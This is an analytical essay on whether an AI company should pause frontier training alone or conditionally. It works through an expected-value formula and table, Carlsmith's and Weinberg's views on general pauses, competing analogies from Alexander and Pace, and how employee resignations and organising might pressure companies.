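Irving denies that a conditional commitment is always easier to obtain than a decision to stop alone, even though a company that promises to pause if its rivals do gives up nothing until they act. A company that stops alone has only its own teams to deal with, while one that makes a conditional promise must also judge what its rivals are doing. Suppose company A makes such a promise, and company B then announces that it has stopped its large training runs, but a newspaper reports that B is still testing new methods on small models. A's executives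 have to decide whether B has met the condition and guess how B would respond if they waited for better evidence. If Irving is right that companies seldom act on ambiguous evidence like this, a sincere promise might never take effect.

His plan doesn't avoid the difficulty altogether. The company must still judge whether others have followed before it decides whether to resume, and the evidence may be just as ambiguous. But it could announce a date on which training will resume unless specified rivals have stopped. A mistake would then set its training back by the length of the trial pause, whereas a company that misjudges a conditional promise may never pause at all.

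Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks resembles this plan in that the company didn't wait for rivals, moved staff to safety work and kept selling products. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. But Anthropic delayed only the start of one training run, and it tied the end of the delay to progress on safety and security rather than to what rivals did. If no rival follows, that will be weak evidence of how rivals would respond to the fuller stop Irving describes.

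### When stopping alone is worth the cost

An expected-value calculation shows what most of the argument is about. Suppose a company cares only about whether humanity avoids catastrophe. Let *p* be the chance of a general pause if the company continues, and *d* how much stopping alone would raise that chance. After a general pause, humanity avoids catastrophe with probability *G*. Without one, it does so with probability *a* if the company has kept its lead and *b* if the company has stopped.

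The chance of a good outcome is *pG* + (1 − *p*)*a* if the company continues, and (*p* + *d*)*G* + (1 − *p* − *d*)*b* if it stops. Stopping is therefore better when

*d*(*G* − *b*) > (1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*).

On the left is the gain from making a general pause more likely. On the right is the value of the lead, *a* − *b*, multiplied by the chance that there would have been no general pause anyway. The table takes *p* as 0.1 and *G* as 0.95, and gives the smallest *d* that justifies stopping:

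| Chance that competition ends well if the company keeps its lead | If the lead is worth 10 points of that chance | If the lead is worth 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 30 points | 8 points |
| 50% | 16 points | 4 points |
| 20% | 11 points | 2 points |

Someone as optimistic about competition as Alexander needs strong evidence that other developers will follow before supporting a company's decision to stop alone, unless that company's lead is worth little. A pessimist needs less evidence, because they expect a general pause to do more good.

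A forum comment, *isn't your squiggle model talking about whether racing is good*, asks for estimates of this kind. Its example is a 30 per cent chance that AI can help solve alignment and a rise of only 3 points in the chance of a global pause. With those figures in the formula, and *p* and *G* unchanged, stopping is right if the lead is worth less than about 2 points. The example can't settle whether to stop without an estimate of what the lead is worth, even though it sounds like an argument for continuing.

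*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a forum post, separates people by how they expect a race to superintelligence to end. Those who expect a catastrophe are more likely to work for an international stop, and those who think modest safety efforts could succeed are more likely to try to make the race go well. This description seems right, but pessimism isn't enough to show that a company should stop alone. In the table, a pessimist who thinks the lead is worth 10 points needs a larger *d* than an optimist who thinks it is worth 2. Only extreme pessimism comes close to settling the question. Someone who thinks competition has a 5 per cent chance of ending well can't value the lead at more than 5 points, so a rise of 5 points in the chance of a general pause is always enough to justify stopping alone.

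The lead could even have negative value. If the leading company sets the pace and its rivals slow down once it stops, everyone gains time, and *b* may be higher than *a*. Stopping would then be right even if no rival paused. Decker expects the reverse, because he thinks trailing companies would take more risks. A company can also have some influence without leading. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei concedes a company can pursue his "race to the top" from second place.

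Irving's version of the pause puts less at risk. Suppose a six-month lead is worth 10 points, divided equally among the months. If no rival follows a one-month trial pause, the company loses a sixth of its lead. In the middle row of the table, the required *d* falls from 16 points to about 3. A short pause will probably persuade fewer rivals than an open-ended one, but it would be worth trying even if it were only about a fifth as persuasive.

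A company might prefer to save its lead for a later pause. Safety researchers may achieve far more in a month once AI systems can do much of the work, and any month of lead the company uses now will be gone by then. This is a serious reason to delay, and it fits the fallback plan well. However, it will seem just as good next year, when the systems will be even more useful. A company that relies on it should say in advance what would make it stop, or it may keep delaying until a rival has taken the lead.

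### Whether a general pause would go well

The table assumes that a general pause almost always works. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) gives reasons to support such a pause and to doubt that it would work that often. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but says he is speaking only for himself. He published the essay in March, months before the dispute, and wrote mainly about restraint by whole countries.

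Carlsmith argues that safety work takes time. If people build the next generation of AI before they have had time to make it safe, it may destroy them, even if AI systems do most of the safety work. Someone who admits that this could happen but opposes all restraint is in effect planning to die in the cases where survival requires slowing down. Carlsmith therefore wants at least to create the option of stopping, which he calls "building the brakes".

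The practical obstacles worry him more. Governments can track chips more easily than ideas. As researchers find better methods, any computing power outside an agreement can produce more capable systems, so the agreement weakens over time. An agreement that allows safety research and approves new systems once they are safe is harder to design than one that simply halts development. The countries involved may have to share valuable secrets to judge what is safe, and may refuse.

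He also thinks restraint could do harm. It could concentrate power in whoever controls the permitted projects, or cede an advantage to authoritarian governments. A badly judged pause might provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. Computing power and methods could also accumulate during a pause, making progress abrupt once the pause ends.

Such worries lower *G*, and they matter most to people who are hopeful about competition. If the lead is worth 10 points, lowering *G* from 0.95 to 0.8 raises the smallest *d* that justifies stopping from 30 to 60 points in the table's top row, but only from 11 to 13 in the bottom row. A person who thinks the race will probably end in disaster can therefore accept a fairly poor pause.

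Weinberg's October report, *Is a "Hardwired Pause" of AI Possible?* (2026), addresses part of the problem. It describes work by a group led by the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday. The group asks whether a pause of at least ten years is feasible if world leaders would prefer to pause, provided they were confident that others were pausing or that they would soon detect cheating. The group concludes that it is. Under its proposal, factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make chips that can run only approved ones, and governments would gradually retire most or all of the old chips. Weinberg had been sceptical that anyone could solve the collective action problem.

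Retiring the old chips would lessen the weakness Carlsmith describes, because less computing power could escape an agreement, although any hidden training chips would become more valuable. The report assumes that leaders are willing to pause, so it is not evidence that they will become willing. But if the report is right, a company that stops alone to encourage a general pause is asking for something governments could do.

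### Which company is the careful one

The value of the lead depends on who would otherwise hold it. Buterin objects that every side can claim to be the responsible one, which is partly an objection to letting each company estimate that value for itself. He bases this on an older essay in which Alexander himself argued that logical debate is an "asymmetric weapon", because it works better for people who are right, while violence works equally well for everyone. Racing seems to be a symmetric weapon, since more chips and faster training help a careless company as much as a careful one.

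Buterin also appeals to the rule that people should treat one another in ways that would improve the world if everyone did the same. He thinks most conflicts may be between sides that each have some valid reason to think they are right, and that showing no mercy in such conflicts can lead everyone to ruin. He says he has only medium confidence in these views.

His objection can decide the formula's result. Suppose companies A and B each think their own lead is worth 10 points, while an outsider can't tell which is more careful. To the outsider, A's lead over B is worth nothing on average, so *a* equals *b*, and A should stop if stopping raises the chance of a general pause even slightly. The objection is weaker where outsiders can see a real difference between companies, for instance from their safety records or independent evaluators' reports.

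Alexander replied that he also favours bargaining, which is why he puts mutual pauses first. He accepts Buterin's point that the safety-minded companies might fail to agree on a pause. But he denies that people who have tried their hardest to strike a bargain and failed should then press the better side to "unilaterally surrender".

### Lesser evils

Alexander supported his reply with four comparisons, which Pace quotes. He thinks American party politics is vicious, but he supports the Democrats as the lesser evil and wouldn't ask their candidates to drop out. He thinks war is evil, but he wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender or good people to desert its army. He would like a world without nuclear weapons, but he doesn't think a country should give up its own while its enemies keep theirs. He hates Twitter, but he stays on it so that bad people don't dominate the conversation. Alexander says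 none of them is a perfect comparison.

Pace offers other analogies. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that has stopped the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them too. In another, a new social media site is so addictive that its users are dying, and a rival group builds an equally deadly site, planning to fix it once everybody has joined. In the last, which is closest to the real case, an employee's company worked on AI safety while another company built a doomsday device. Now the employee's company is building one too, because its people are more upstanding and slightly smarter about safety.

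In Alexander's examples, such as the Democrats winning an election or Ukraine winning the war, the better side's victory doesn't itself threaten to kill everyone. In Pace's examples, the better side is building the same dangerous thing as the worse one. AI is more like Pace's examples if a careful company's system could easily go wrong, and more like Alexander's if it probably wouldn't. Choosing between the analogies therefore depends on how likely alignment is to succeed under competition.

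Pace's examples have a weakness too. The Mexican government has already stopped the cartels when it decides what to do about the citizens, whereas Alexander's fallback is for a world in which nobody has stopped the less careful companies. A better test would be what people should do about the armed citizens while the cartels are still winning, a question many readers would find much harder. The doomsday-device example avoids this problem because the other company is still at work.

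The formula leaves out an underlying disagreement about whether building such a system is wrong whatever others do. Mowshowitz says he is not a deontologist (someone who thinks some acts are wrong regardless of their results), but he calls helping to build a thing that might kill everyone "rather deontologically evil". He still allows that a very good reason could justify it, which amounts to requiring that continuing be much better than stopping. If the required margin were 5 percentage points and continuing improved humanity's chances by 3, a company that accepted that requirement would stop. Estimates of *d* or the lead don't matter to someone who thinks the act is absolutely forbidden.

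Alexander compared working for a frontier company with using its products. Mowshowitz finds the comparison very confused, because one customer's payments contribute far less than active work on the system. He also rejects outright the defence that someone else would do the work anyway. Whether someone else would do it may still be relevant to a person who wants to know what leaving would achieve, even if it can't make wrongful work permissible.

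### Employees who quit

If a company pauses, it stops a whole research programme, and its rivals can make up for only part of the lost work, with some delay. A company can usually replace an engineer who resigns, except for the few whose skills are very scarce. The direct effect of most resignations on the pace of AI development is therefore easier to offset than the effect of a company's pause.

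The effect of resigning also depends on the job. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* reports that Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google, where he had worked on a new generation of chips to make AI much faster and cheaper. He said that AI was already progressing too fast. If Google replaces him only slowly or partly, the chips arrive a little later. But if a safety researcher resigns and is replaced slowly, less safety work gets done. A replacement hired quickly might be less willing to object to a dangerous decision. The demand that Alexander attacks makes no exception for safety researchers, and it seems weakest when applied to them.

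Resignations can also change what other people believe, and a company can't undo that by hiring a replacement. The same newsletter describes a surge of attention after the Hugging Face attack, which it says reached a tipping point when the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned. It quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that the importance voters gave to AI rose as much in one week as in the previous year, although AI still ranked 22nd out of 39 issues. Nate Soares, one of the inventors of functional decision theory, had arranged to discuss the danger with one member of Congress, and about six came by to ask questions.

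The attack and the resignation happened too close together for anyone to say how much each contributed. A hundred prominent resignations also wouldn't have a hundred times the effect of one, since each later one would be less surprising. Still, an employee can resign today without persuading a board, and a warning is more credible from someone who has given up a well-paid job. But employees who leave can no longer see what the company is doing or object from inside.

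### Promises between employees

Alexander later wrote that the argument hadn't settled whether employees should quit, but had put him in touch with organisers on both sides. Employees who plan to stay are increasingly interested in organising, and the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff is already helping them. They may not need a formal union, because US labour law protects two or more employees who act together over working conditions.

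Employees are harder to replace when they organise. A company can cover for one missing researcher while it hires another, but if a dozen leading researchers refuse together, few people remain who could do the work or train newcomers. Alexander thinks this scarcity protects them better than the law does. Employees who strike over issues unrelated to their working conditions lose their legal protection against dismissal, but an AI company would be reluctant to fire dozens of people worth tens of millions of dollars each.

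Alexander also suggests that staff could make agreements their employers can't, because negotiations between unions get less antitrust scrutiny than negotiations between companies. Suppose OpenAI tells its researchers to adopt a design that is harder to monitor, because Anthropic will otherwise adopt it first. The researchers could ask Anthropic's staff whether they would strike if Anthropic adopted it. If both groups promise to refuse, neither company has to worry that the other will use the design to get ahead. He thinks that in an extreme case, two unions could force the beginnings of a pause on their employers.

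This would be a conditional commitment across companies, and it might avoid part of Irving's difficulty. It is easier to tell whether a company has started to use a particular design than whether a rival has really paused, and the people who build the systems would know before any outside inspector. But they might break confidentiality rules by telling the other company's staff, and OpenAI has already dismissed researchers over an alleged leak. Alexander admits that his example may be borderline legal. It would look worse if the two chief executives had quietly encouraged it, and better if it had a plausible connection with working conditions.

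Even without a pact, organised employees could make their company's promises more believable. A chief executive who promises to pause can change his mind, and at present nobody inside the company can hold him to it. A rival would have better reason to trust the promise if employees had said publicly that they would strike or speak out when he broke it.

Meta or the Chinese developer DeepSeek could still build what staff at the other companies refused to build. Staff are most likely to organise where many already worry about safety, so this pressure, like the call to stop, falls mainly on the more careful companies. Many employees also own shares and would lose money if their company fell behind. An agreement enforced by strikes would last only as long as the companies needed the strikers, and Alexander urges employees to act soon because AI could begin to make them obsolete as early as next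 year.
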